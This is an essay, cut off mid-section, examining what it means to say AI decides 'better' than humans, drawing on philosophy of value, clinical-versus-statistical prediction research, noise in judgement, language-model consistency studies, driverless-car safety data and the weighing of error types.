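# What "better" means when AI is said to decide better than humans

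## What is being compared when AI is said to decide better

Researchers who compare AI systems with doctors, judges or other experts usually give both the same cases and count how often each gets the answer right. When the system scores higher, many readers conclude that it decides better. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), for instance, reports that an OpenAI model reached a correct or close-to-correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency-room cases, against 55% for physicians.

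The Semafor item compares more than the two percentages. "Outperforms" ranks the model above the physicians. Semafor then reports a forecast from the journal *Science* that AI agents will probably be commonplace in emergency medicine in ten years and will bring faster and better-informed decisions. It adds the opinion of a medical-AI chief executive that doctors who do not already ask frontier models for a second opinion come close to malpractice. Within a few lines, the item moves from a count of diagnoses to a claim about decisions, and then to a criticism of doctors who ignore AI. Neither step is absurd, but each needs a premise that the count does not establish.

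### Predictions, decisions and outcomes

A diagnosis is a judgement of what is the case, a prediction is a judgement of what will happen, a decision is a choice of what to do, and an outcome is what follows. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Jeff Helzner, 2026) uses an example from insurance, in which someone must send each new claim to either ordinary handling or a more specialised review without yet knowing how severe the claim is or whether it will end in court. An estimate that a claim has a one-in-five chance of litigation is a prediction. Sending the claim to a specialist is a decision, and a colleague who shares the prediction might keep it in ordinary handling because specialists are scarce. The outcome is whether the claim settles without litigation, which becomes known months or years later.

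Semafor's percentages cover only diagnosis. A doctor who suspects sepsis rather than seasonal flu still has to choose whether to start treatment, order another test or wait, and the headline gives no information about how well the model or the physicians would have made that choice.

The outcome of a decision is an unreliable guide to its quality. Suppose everyone knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a bet on it wins £10 on heads and loses £10 on tails. Accepting the bet gains an average of 0.6 × £10 − 0.4 × £10 = £2 a toss, while declining gains nothing. Accepting is therefore the better decision for anyone who cares only about the money and can afford to lose £10. Someone who accepts still has a 40% chance of losing on any single toss, so one loss doesn't show that declining would have been the better decision.

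Someone who always accepts the bet still loses money overall about 17% of the time over ten tosses, but less than 2% of the time over a hundred. This is why an average over many cases can be decent evidence of decision quality when a single case is nearly worthless. The average works here because the odds and stakes stay the same and someone records every result. But it measures only money, not how much the money matters to the bettor. If the bettor needs the £10 to get home, and a night at the station would be far worse than winning £10 would be good, accepting is a poor decision at the same odds. The quality of a decision depends on the evidence and options available at the time, and on how much the possible consequences matter to whoever bears them.

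Helzner applies this to test sets. If an insurer labels a triage decision correct whenever the claim later settles quietly, a lucky careless decision counts as correct and an unlucky sensible one as a mistake. He would keep the labels where good ones exist, but also check whether the decider's choices respond to probabilities and consequences as some stated rule requires. His example is maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the consequences are. Such coherence is worth testing, especially where labels are scarce or record only one reviewer's opinion, but a coherent decider can still be badly wrong about the world. A triager who wrongly believes that claims filed on Mondays never go to court, for example, can follow the rule exactly and misroute every Monday claim.

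### Better at what, and for what

The word "better" is also difficult because it is the comparative of "good". In 1956 the philosopher Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* that "good" always needs a noun. If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with keener sight sees that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. But they couldn't learn that it is a good car by combining one report that it is good with another that it is a car. Geach called adjectives of this kind attributive. "Big" is another, since a big flea is not a big animal. What counts as good depends on the noun, and often on what the thing is for, so someone who doesn't know what hygrometers are for doesn't really know what a good hygrometer is.

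Diagnosing is part of an emergency room doctor's work, but a better diagnostician is not necessarily a better doctor, just as a big flea is not a big animal. Geach gave the example of a chess move, which is a human act but can be a good move without being a good human act.

Geach also thought some nouns, such as "event", were too empty to set any standard. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, but Geach saw no sense in asking whether it was a good event. "Decision" is nearly as empty. A triage decision has a specific job to do, which provides a standard for judging it, but "AI makes better decisions" provides hardly any.

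In an overview of its researchers' work, Cambridge Judge Business School says that AI makes better decisions than humans when the decision is data-driven and logic-based, but not when it calls for intuition, ethical judgement, adaptability or strategic foresight. One of the overview's examples suggests that sorting decisions by type is not enough. In a business simulation of the car industry, AI was faster at designing high-performing products and at optimising costs and supply chains, but AI-driven chief executives failed when market conditions changed unexpectedly. The job was the same throughout, so whether AI or humans did it better depends on whether one measures products and costs or survival when the market changes. The researchers state what they think a chief executive's job is for, which is maximising shareholder value. Readers can therefore dispute that purpose, which they could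 not do if the researchers had said only that one decider was "better".

In *Goodness and Advice* (1999), Judith Jarvis Thomson goes further than Geach and denies that there is any such property as goodness. She argues that things are only ever good in some way. St Francis was good because he was just and kind, and chocolate is good because it tastes good. If both had the same property, it should make sense to ask which had more of it, but she doubts that anyone can make sense of asking whether St Francis was better than chocolate. Her earlier paper, *On Some Ways in Which A Thing Can be Good* (1992), distinguishes two ways of being good. A good dancer is good at an activity, while a good hammer is good for use in achieving a purpose.

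People judge AI systems both by how accurate their decisions are and by the results of using them, and easily shift from one to the other. A model might diagnose illnesses more accurately than physicians without helping more patients recover. For example, its additional correct diagnoses might be of illnesses that nobody can treat, or doctors might overrule it when it is right.

Not everyone accepts that the idea of plain goodness is confused. It seems possible to think nerve gas is bad while granting that a particular canister holds excellent nerve gas. Consequentialists, who hold that people ought to do whatever makes the world go best, need whole worlds to be better or worse without qualification, which is why Thomson rejects their view. The claim about AI does not depend on this dispute. As Thomson points out, consequentialism by itself leaves open what makes one world better than another,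 so a consequentialist has to add a standard, such as that pleasure counts in favour and pain against. Anyone who ranks a model above a doctor likewise has to say what makes it better, whether or not they believe in plain goodness.

### From a score to a recommendation

Even if everyone agrees on the standard, a higher score may not show whom to use. R. M. Hare, whose account of "good" was of the kind Geach attacked, separated the criteria for calling a thing good from what a speaker does in calling it good. Moral Apologetics, in *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*, explains the distinction with a knife. The knife's sharpness is a descriptive fact, which a speaker may use as the criterion for calling it good. In calling it good, the speaker commends it and endorses the principle that sharp knives are good. Hare called that endorsement a decision of principle, and it remains up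 to the speaker even after inspection shows that the knife is sharp.

Hare gave some practical advice on setting out arguments about what to do. In *The Language of Morals* (1952) he recommended keeping value-words in the major premise, which states the principle, and making the minor premise, which states the facts, as factual as possible. Otherwise an ambiguous term can slip in between the two. For the emergency-room case the argument would run:

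- **Principle:** a hospital ought to take second opinions from whichever source is right, or nearly right, about the illness more often.
- **Fact:** on the test cases the model was right or nearly right 67% of the time, and the physicians 55%.
- **Conclusion:** the hospital ought to take its second opinions from the model.

The study is evidence only for the second line, and strictly only for cases like those in the test. A hospital can accept that line and still reject the first, perhaps because it cares more about catching the few deadly illnesses than about the overall share of right answers. The argument could instead use "better" in both lines, with "hospitals ought to use the better diagnostician" as the principle and "the model diagnoses better" as the factual premise. Few would object to that principle, but the argument only looks valid, because "better" means "more worth using" in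 the principle and "more often right" in the factual premise. This wording also leaves out the choice the hospital had to make about what matters more.

Geach denied that "good" is mainly used to commend. He could call someone a good burglar without commending him, and a newspaper report that a batsman played on a good wicket simply describes the wicket. On his account "good" describes, and it guides choice because people who want a thing of some kind will normally choose one they think is good of that kind. Hare's theory has not held up especially well either, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* says posterity is unlikely to ratify its logical validity. But the two accounts have much the same implication for the hospital. On Hare's, the hospital must still decide whether to endorse the principle, and on Geach's, the score guides the hospital only if it wants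 a diagnostician that is good in the way the score measures.

### An empirical claim with a value inside it

Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, argues against removing value-laden terms from science, as researchers would do if they dropped "better" and reported only the numbers. She calls a hypothesis mixed if it makes an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. One of her examples is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being". Testing it requires both data on commuters and a view of whether well-being consists in pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life or something more like flourishing.

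The claim that "AI decides better" seems to be partly empirical and partly a value judgment. The hypothesis is that, on some class of cases, a system's decisions are of higher quality than those of a group of experts. Data could refute that statistical relation, but measuring "quality" requires a view of what decisions of that class ought to achieve. The sentence with the percentages is closer to value-free, though perhaps not completely. Someone has to decide how close a close-to-correct diagnosis must be, and for a fever that could be flu or sepsis, that is hard to do without considering what happens to the patient.

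Ten thousand more test cases would make the estimate of 67% more precise without changing what "better" means, so the value judgement would remain. Alexandrova distinguishes mixed claims from the better-known case in which values determine how much evidence people demand. Regulators, for example, act on fairly thin evidence that a drug causes heart attacks because ignoring a true warning would do so much harm. A mixed claim would remain value-laden even if moral considerations played no part in setting the level of evidence required.

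The choice of measure also limits what a study can find. Alexandrova observes that psychologists who use life-satisfaction questionnaires cannot identify someone who complains constantly but is doing well. Likewise, if doctors get credit only for naming the illness, researchers cannot identify a doctor who is good at recognizing when it is too early to diagnose and keeping the patient in overnight.

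One remedy, which Alexandrova draws from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, is to turn a mixed claim into a conditional: *if* decision quality is the share of correct diagnoses, *then* the model decides better. She objects that somebody still has to choose the if-clause, and that such choices recur throughout a study. Scientists who know the facts of a field have also often learned something about its values, and a strict division of labour would waste that knowledge. Uwe Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, replies that the conditional has fewer drawbacks than she fears. Researchers could adopt the definition that most people in a community hold, or report how many people hold it, and whoever sets the standard can still consult the scientists. He also thinks that stating claims as conditionals helps guard against the two dangers that worry her most. One is inattention, where researchers fail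 to notice that they are making a value judgement. Her example is a UK Treasury economist who insisted that cost-benefit analysis is simply what evaluation means. The other is imposition, where researchers build in a value that the people they study have good reason to reject.

Peters seems right about the conditional form, and Alexandrova seems right that the form is not enough. A conditional shows readers which definition of "better" the researchers used, but that definition may not be sensible. For example, "If the better diagnostician is the faster one, then the model is better" may well be true, but it shouldn't matter to a hospital, because speed alone doesn't make a diagnostician better.

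### The claim written out in full

What a complete claim needs, then, is a conditional with more than one blank in it:

> Decider A is better than human H, at task T, by standard S, for purpose P, with weights W.

The standard is what the decisions are scored against, the purpose is what the decisions are for, and the weights set how much each kind of error counts. The table shows the form filled in for an invented case of claims triage and for Semafor's headline.

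| Part | Claims triage | Emergency-room headline |
|---|---|---|
| A | a triage program | an OpenAI model with medical profiles and patient histories |
| H | an experienced adjuster with the same files | physicians |
| T | choosing ordinary handling or specialist review | naming the illness |
| S | whether the claim later proved complex | a correct or close-to-correct diagnosis |
| P | getting complex claims to specialists early | blank |
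| W | one missed complex claim counts as ten needless reviews | blank (a plain percentage counts every case alike) |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims prove complex. The program misses 10 of them and unnecessarily sends 150 routine claims to a specialist, while the adjuster misses 30 and unnecessarily sends 50. If a missed complex claim counts ten times as much as an unnecessary referral, the program is better, with a weighted error total of 10 × 10 + 150 = 250 against the adjuster's 30 × 10 + 50 = 350. If all errors count equally, the adjuster is better, with 80 errors against the program's 160.

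People who accept the form still disagree about what belongs in it, and the literature contains four positions. The simplest is that a better decider is more accurate and more consistent, so a good enough standard settles the matter. A second is that deciders cannot be ranked until someone has said how much worse one kind of error is than another. A third is that how a decision is made, and who makes it, is part of its quality, so a score for results can never be the whole comparison. The fourth, held by some philosophers, is that in certain cases neither decider is better, or nobody can know which is, however carefully people fill in the form.

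## The view that better means more accurate and more consistent

People who define a better decider as a more accurate and more consistent one began collecting evidence long before language models existed. Much of that evidence concerns formulas simple enough to work out by hand.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies that compared experts with formulas. In clinical prediction, an expert forms an overall judgement from the information about a person, while in statistical prediction a formula combines the information using fixed weights. A university might use either method to predict how its professors will rate a graduate student from her exam score, grades and letters of recommendation. Meehl found that formulas fitted to past cases did better than experts. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper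 Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) found no study in which experts did better when both had the same information in a form that a formula could use.

William Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour. On average, mechanical methods, such as formulas, were about 10% more accurate than clinicians. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Rough ties were therefore common, and the case for formulas is mainly that they rarely do much worse than clinicians and cost almost nothing to run. Grove and Meehl had suggested in 1996 that the clinicians' few wins came from chance and from extra information some of them had.

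These results are about predictions, but Dawes thought it was often a short step from a prediction to a decision. A department with a fixed number of places wants the best applicants who will come, so it mostly needs an accurate ranking. The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further and say that experts making high-stakes judgements would sometimes do better to have a smart eight-year-old solve a formula for each case, and then do what the child says.

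### Why a formula can beat the expert it imitates

Psychologists have even built formulas that imitate individual experts. They find the weights that best reproduce an expert's past predictions, then use the formula in the expert's place. The formula usually predicts better than the expert does, even though it is never fitted to real outcomes. In one study that Dawes describes, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures of ability and personality. In every case, the formula built from a student's predictions predicted more accurately than that student.

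The usual explanation is that people apply their own policy unevenly. Write a judge's prediction as J = P + e, where P is what the judge's normal weights imply and e is scatter from tiredness, mood or whatever case came before. If the scatter has nothing to do with P or with the real outcome Y, then:

> corr(J, Y) = corr(P, Y) × √(var P / (var P + var e))

A correlation of 1 means that the predictions track the outcomes perfectly, and 0 means that they don't track them at all. Suppose the policy alone correlates .50 with real grades but accounts for 44% of the variation in the judge's predictions. The judge's predictions then correlate .50 × √.44 ≈ .33 with the grades, while a formula that applies the policy without the scatter correlates .50 with them. These numbers match the averages in the Illinois study.

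Dawes suspected that this was only part of the explanation. He and his colleague Bernard Corrigan built formulas with random weights, except that each factor had to count in the right direction, so higher test scores, for example, always helped. The table gives the average correlations Dawes reports. The regression column shows weights fitted to one set of real outcomes and tested on another.

| Task | Judges | Formulas built from the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
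|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later ratings by professors | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' own, and equal weights did better than both. The exact weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same factors tend to agree. Even if X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate .80. The experts contributed by knowing what to look at. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsies, recorded particular features and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula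 that combined the features they had recorded predicted survival.

Most of the winning correlations in the table are still low. A dean told Dawes that a formula correlating .4 with later ratings was not much better than a committee correlating .2, since "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variance is better than explaining 4%, and that perhaps no one could predict much of the rest. Dawes seems right that the formula is better, but the dean had a point too, because a formula can be more accurate than the experts and still be wrong about a great many people.

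### Noise

The scatter in the equation is an example of what Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call noise, or unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* compares judges with people shooting at a target. A team with a bent gunsight puts its shots in a tight cluster away from the bull's-eye, which illustrates bias. A noisy team scatters its shots. Someone looking at the back of the target, where no bull's-eye shows, can still see the scatter. Researchers can likewise measure noise in a court or a hospital without knowing any of the right answers.

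If squared error measures how serious a mistake is, the average seriousness is bias² + noise². Suppose surveyors value houses £20,000 too high on average, with a standard deviation of £40,000 around that average. In units of £10,000, their average squared error is 2² + 4² = 20. A formula that always comes out £30,000 too high has a squared error of 3² = 9. The formula is more biased than the surveyors but still much more accurate. This is the main reason supporters of the view care about consistency as well as bias.

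Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* divides noise in judgment by source. Level noise is a difference in average severity between people. Pattern noise is a difference in which cases they treat severely. For example, a generally lenient judge may be harsh with repeat offenders. Occasion noise is variation within one person, who may be stricter when tired. In one study of criminal sentencing that the book cites, the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years on average. The book also mentions software developers whose own estimates of the same task, made on two separate days, differed by 71% on average.

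Their best-known example is asylum. The book says that one US judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, but those figures come from *Refugee Roulette*, by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, and cover only Colombian applicants in the Miami immigration court. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, a broader analysis of later court records, put the median gap between judges on the same bench at over 56 percentage points. Comparing judges on the same bench matters because, as TRAC explains elsewhere, different courts hear applicants from different countries, with different access to lawyers, so a gap between two courts may partly reflect the cases. Where a court assigns cases at random, its judges see similar mixtures.

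A gap that size implies a minimum number of mistakes. Suppose the two Miami judges had ruled on the same 100 cases, with one granting 5 and the other 88. They would have disagreed on at least 83. If each case has one right answer, every disagreement contains one mistake, so at least 83 of their 200 rulings would be wrong. We can't tell from this calculation which judge made most of the mistakes. We also can't conclude that a consistent decider would do better, since a program that refused everybody would have no noise. Ramji-Nogales and her colleagues recommended better training and stronger appeals, and did not propose quotas for judges.

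### Whether algorithms give identical cases identical answers

Sunstein says that algorithms give the same answer every time and so cannot be noisy, although they may be biased or make big mistakes (*Using Algorithms in Governance*, The Regulatory Review, 2023). He also says that public agencies that use algorithms to eliminate noise prevent unequal treatment (*Governing by Algorithm?*, 2022), and that an algorithm outperformed judges at bail decisions partly because it was not noisy (*The Use of Algorithms in Society*, Blog of the APA, 2023).

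He is right about the formulas that Meehl and Dawes studied. An equal-weight formula gives two applicants with the same scores the same total, whenever it is used. A language model, by contrast, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by computing a probability for each possible next token and picking one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. At zero it should always pick the most likely token, but tiny rounding differences in the computation can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely.

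*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested models' consistency on 500 hard legal questions, each asking which of two parties should win. Each model was given every question 20 times, with identical text and the temperature at zero. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. This is a strict measure, because one different answer in 20 counts as instability, and both models are old. But newer studies still find variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), models grading other models' answers at a temperature of 1 flipped their verdicts 13.6% of the time on repetition. In *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored the same passage 5.24 one night and 4.48 the next, which would be a pass and then a fail if the pass mark were 5.

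Variation between runs is fairly easy to reduce. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes Jev, a specialised model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a grading criterion. When Jev graded a set of chemistry answers five times in one version of the task, 2.9% of its verdicts changed at least once, all in cases where the average probability was close to 50%. Anyone using a language model can also ask it several times and take the majority answer. If a model gives its more usual answer 80% of the time, a majority of five independent runs gives that answer 94% of the time.

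Repeating a question doesn't help when the answer depends on how the question is worded. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models as judges on 880 items and found that, on all four kinds of task, models agreed with themselves less when a question was reworded than when it was repeated. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), a study of mostly small models, shuffling the order of the questions changed only 0.52% of decisions, while swapping the order of the answer options changed 38% to 73%. Such a model would pass a test of whether it repeats its answers, even though its decisions depend partly on which option comes first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also found that averaging repeated answers to moral dilemmas could not remove the inconsistency that came from the form of the question.

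This matters more to Sunstein's argument about equal treatment than repetition does. No two asylum seekers hand in identical files, but they can reasonably ask that two people with equivalent claims get the same result even if one has a clumsier translator. How often AI fails that test depends heavily on the model. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added slang, typing errors and similar surface noise to texts that models were judging. One kind of change flipped 12% of a Llama model's verdicts, but most changes flipped only about 2% of a GPT model's verdicts, and newer or larger models tended to be steadier.

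None of this shows that language models are noisier than people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, three model judges agreed with one another far more than the human annotators did. So supporters of the view can still claim that models are less noisy than people, though not noise-free, which preserves most of their argument. But they have to measure the noise in each system, with its actual settings and instructions, instead of assuming it is zero. They also have to check accuracy separately. In the same study, the models agreed with one another more than with the humans, and the paper concludes that "reliability is not validity".

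Repeating a question does not detect another kind of inconsistency, a mismatch between how a person or model assesses a case and what they decide about it. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), experts and language models rated how well people with neurodevelopmental disorders functioned and decided whether to grant each person a disability benefit. The study found no significant relation between the ratings and the decisions among either experts or models, though the expert sample was small, so it might have missed a weak relation among experts.

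### Driverless cars

Road safety suits this view better than asylum law does. Almost everyone agrees that fewer injuries are better, and police and insurers record crashes whether a person or a machine is driving. In *Robophobia*, the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods argues that what matters most about any machine is whether it outperforms the current method, but that people expect driverless cars to be perfect. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the governor shut the programme down, but he announced no special change of policy in response to the 1,010 people killed by human drivers in the state that year.

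The principle is good, but the figures Woods uses show how easily a comparison can go wrong. Tesla reported one crash for every 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous system switched on, against a US average of one every 492,000 miles, and Woods concludes that the Teslas crashed about seven times less often. However, a human was supervising the Tesla system, so the figures compare people helped by software with drivers in general. Drivers also tend to use such systems on easier roads, the average car is older than a Tesla, and the company chose its own definition of a crash.

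Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) made a much better comparison in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They took the crashes of Waymo's driverless taxis from reports that US law requires and compared them with human crash rates for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused any reported injury, that set off an airbag or that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where the rate of crashes with a reported injury was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the eleven crash types studied.

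Kusano and his co-authors work for Waymo, which is a reason to want independent replication, although the crash reports are public. The figures for human drivers depend on an estimate of how many minor crashes nobody reports to the police. The results come from a few cities with little snow, so they are weak evidence about icy roads in Minnesota. Even so, the reduction is large enough to allow for considerable error, and the claim that the system drives more safely than the average human on those streets seems well supported.

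The average for human drivers, though, includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A sober driver in a new car with automatic braking would be harder to beat. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used insurance claims to test the effect of newer cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent models. This suggests that newer cars explain very little of Waymo's advantage, but the study did not isolate careful drivers.

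### Better than which human

Many critics of formulas have said that the experts in the studies were not good enough. A university vice-president told Dawes that his research proved only that he had used poor judges. Dawes answered that in 25 years nobody had produced better ones, and that the outstanding individuals in his data did not change the result much. Of 29 clinicians who tried to tell neurosis from psychosis, 5 beat the equal-weight formula and none beat the fitted one. Of 43 loan officers predicting bankruptcies, 9 did better than the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities.

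In practice, a hospital thinking of replacing a night-shift doctor's judgement with an AI system should compare the system with the doctors who work nights, not with the best diagnostician in the country. The best performer in any one test has usually been lucky as well as good, and the hospital would have to identify that person in advance. But a patient who can choose an outstanding specialist learns little from hearing that a model beats the average physician.

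The comparison also depends on what information the humans had. Dawes limited his claim to cases where both sides had the same codable information, which excludes anything a doctor notices but nobody writes down. Giving doctors and a model the same typed notes is a fair test of reasoning from notes, but it is weaker evidence of how they compare on the ward, where the doctor can see the patient. A test can also be biased against the model, because allowing unlimited time hides the practical advantage of reading a whole medical history in seconds.

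Kevin Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines used in evaluations of AI models. A human baseline is the group of people whose performance researchers compare with the model's, along with the information, tools and time those people are given. Wei and his colleagues concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the differences reliably, even though developers often use such baselines to claim "super-human" performance. A poor baseline can bias the comparison in either direction, so this finding does not show that the models were worse than people thought. Bored, underpaid volunteers make the model look better than it is, while a few hand-picked experts can make it look worse.

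Finally, comparisons differ in whether the people have the system's help. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, humans and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The combinations tended to beat the human alone when the human was the stronger of the two, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. A hospital therefore has to test its doctors using a model to learn how well they will do with it, because it can't work that out from separate scores for the doctors and the model.

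### Averages and rare, grave cases

A system can make fewer errors than humans overall but more of the most serious ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients have a rare and deadly illness. A program misdiagnoses 3% of the ordinary patients and 40% of the deadly cases, which makes 297 + 40 = 337 errors. Doctors misdiagnose 6% of the ordinary patients and 10% of the deadly cases, which makes 594 + 10 = 604. The program is right 96.6% of the time and the doctors 94%, but the program misses four times as many deadly cases. A test on 500 typical patients would probably not reveal this, because it would include only about five deadly cases, of which the program might miss two and the doctors one or none.

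Supporters of the accuracy view can reasonably answer that the test should include enough grave cases and score them separately. If the system is better there too, the objection no longer holds. Dawes gives an example from Denver, where the police wanted a new bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and opponents feared that it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on each point separately. They found one with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the bullet in use, so people could prefer it without deciding how much injury more stopping power was worth.

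Waymo's record looks somewhat like this, because no type of crash became significantly more common. But finding no significant difference is weak evidence when crashes are few, and fatal crashes are the rarest. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, average human drivers would cause about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles, and would have nearly an even chance of causing none. A system would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that its rate was below that average. The evidence on injuries makes a lower death rate likely, since most fatal crashes are of the types that became rarer, but this is still an inference from common events to rare ones.

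If neither decider is better on every measure of accuracy, accuracy alone is not enough to rank them. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that differences between diagnostic rules and clinicians probably came from different thresholds for calling a case positive. A rule with a lower threshold flags more patients, so it misses fewer illnesses and raises more false alarms without being any better at telling the sick from the well.

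### When every decider makes the same mistake

One advantage of noise in human decisions is that different people make different mistakes. If many institutions replace their decision-makers with the same model, they may all make the same mistakes. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture.

Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers. Human recruiters wrongly reject 20% of them, independently of one another. The employers then switch to a single model that wrongly rejects 10%, and wrongful rejections fall from 2,000 to 1,000. With human recruiters, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten employers was 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The model rejects the same 100 people at every employer. Each employer makes better decisions than before, but 100 qualified people who would almost certainly have found a job now have none.

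The example exaggerates the contrast, because human recruiters are not independent. They went to similar schools, read the same advice and often share the same prejudices. If a common prejudice already led all ten to reject the same 50 applicants, the switch would roughly double the number shut out. Kahneman and his co-authors call shared errors of this kind bias, and a model might well have less of it. The harm from monoculture therefore depends on how varied the human errors were, which researchers have to measure.

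Whether the more accurate and consistent decider is better also depends on whether anyone gets a second decision. If each patient is diagnosed only once, a model that misses the same 10% of illnesses every time harms fewer patients on average than doctors who each miss a different 20%. But two independent doctors who each miss an illness 20% of the time will both miss it only 4% of the time, while the model will still miss 10% if asked twice. Sibony and Sunstein recommend second opinions to reduce noise, and these work because the second person may see what the first one missed. An asylum seeker whose appeal went to the same model that had refused her would not have this protection.

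Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that competition can lead firms into this position. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool, and each does better by adopting an algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately than its own staff do. But when both adopt it, the average quality of the people they hire can fall, because the firm that chooses second works down the same ranking, with the same mistakes, whereas its own staff would have assessed the candidates afresh.

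Buying models from different companies may not restore the variety. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The full title of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* describes the specialised graders and the language models as "Wrong in the Same Places".

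An advantage of shared errors is that people can fix them all at once. An engineer who finds that a model overlooks a certain kind of fracture can correct it for every hospital that uses the model, whereas nobody can retrain thousands of radiologists that quickly. Driverless cars already benefit from this, since a single software update can reach the whole fleet. But someone has to notice the error first. In hospitals, that often happens because another doctor looks at the same scan and disagrees, so a hospital that wants to catch the model's mistakes has a reason to keep some people reading scans without it.

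## The view that better depends on how errors are weighed

Decision theorists, many economists and many philosophers of science think a ranking of deciders has no practical meaning until someone states how bad each kind of error is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients at a screening clinic are ill, and a clinician and an AI system each decide whom to flag for treatment.

| | Clinician | AI |
|---|---|---|
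| Ill patients flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 20 |
| Healthy patients flagged (false alarms) | 180 | 45 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 720 | 855 |
| Share of all patients judged correctly | 81% | 93.5% |

The AI is right much more often, but it misses twice as many ill patients. Let r be the cost ratio, the number of times worse a missed case is than a false alarm. If each false alarm costs 1, the clinician's errors cost 10r + 180 and the AI's cost 20r + 45. The AI's errors cost less when:

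> 20r + 45 < 10r + 180, which means r < 13.5

So the AI is better only if a missed case is less than 13.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If the illness progresses slowly and next year's screening will probably catch it, a missed case may well be less bad than that. If the illness is sepsis, and a false alarm means a blood test and an hour's wait, a missed case could easily be 50 times as bad, and the clinic should prefer the clinician.

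Ranking the two by accuracy gives a missed illness the same weight as a false alarm. By that measure, a decider who flags nobody would do better than the clinician, since they would be right about all 900 healthy patients and therefore 90% accurate. Hardly anyone believes that missing a serious illness is no worse than a false alarm, but people who choose a decider only because it is more accurate are acting as if they believe it.

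### How sure is sure enough

The argument that people cannot avoid weighing errors is much older than medical AI. Richard Rudner applied it to science in general in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a scientist should demand a very high probability before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but a much lower one before accepting that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is free of defects.

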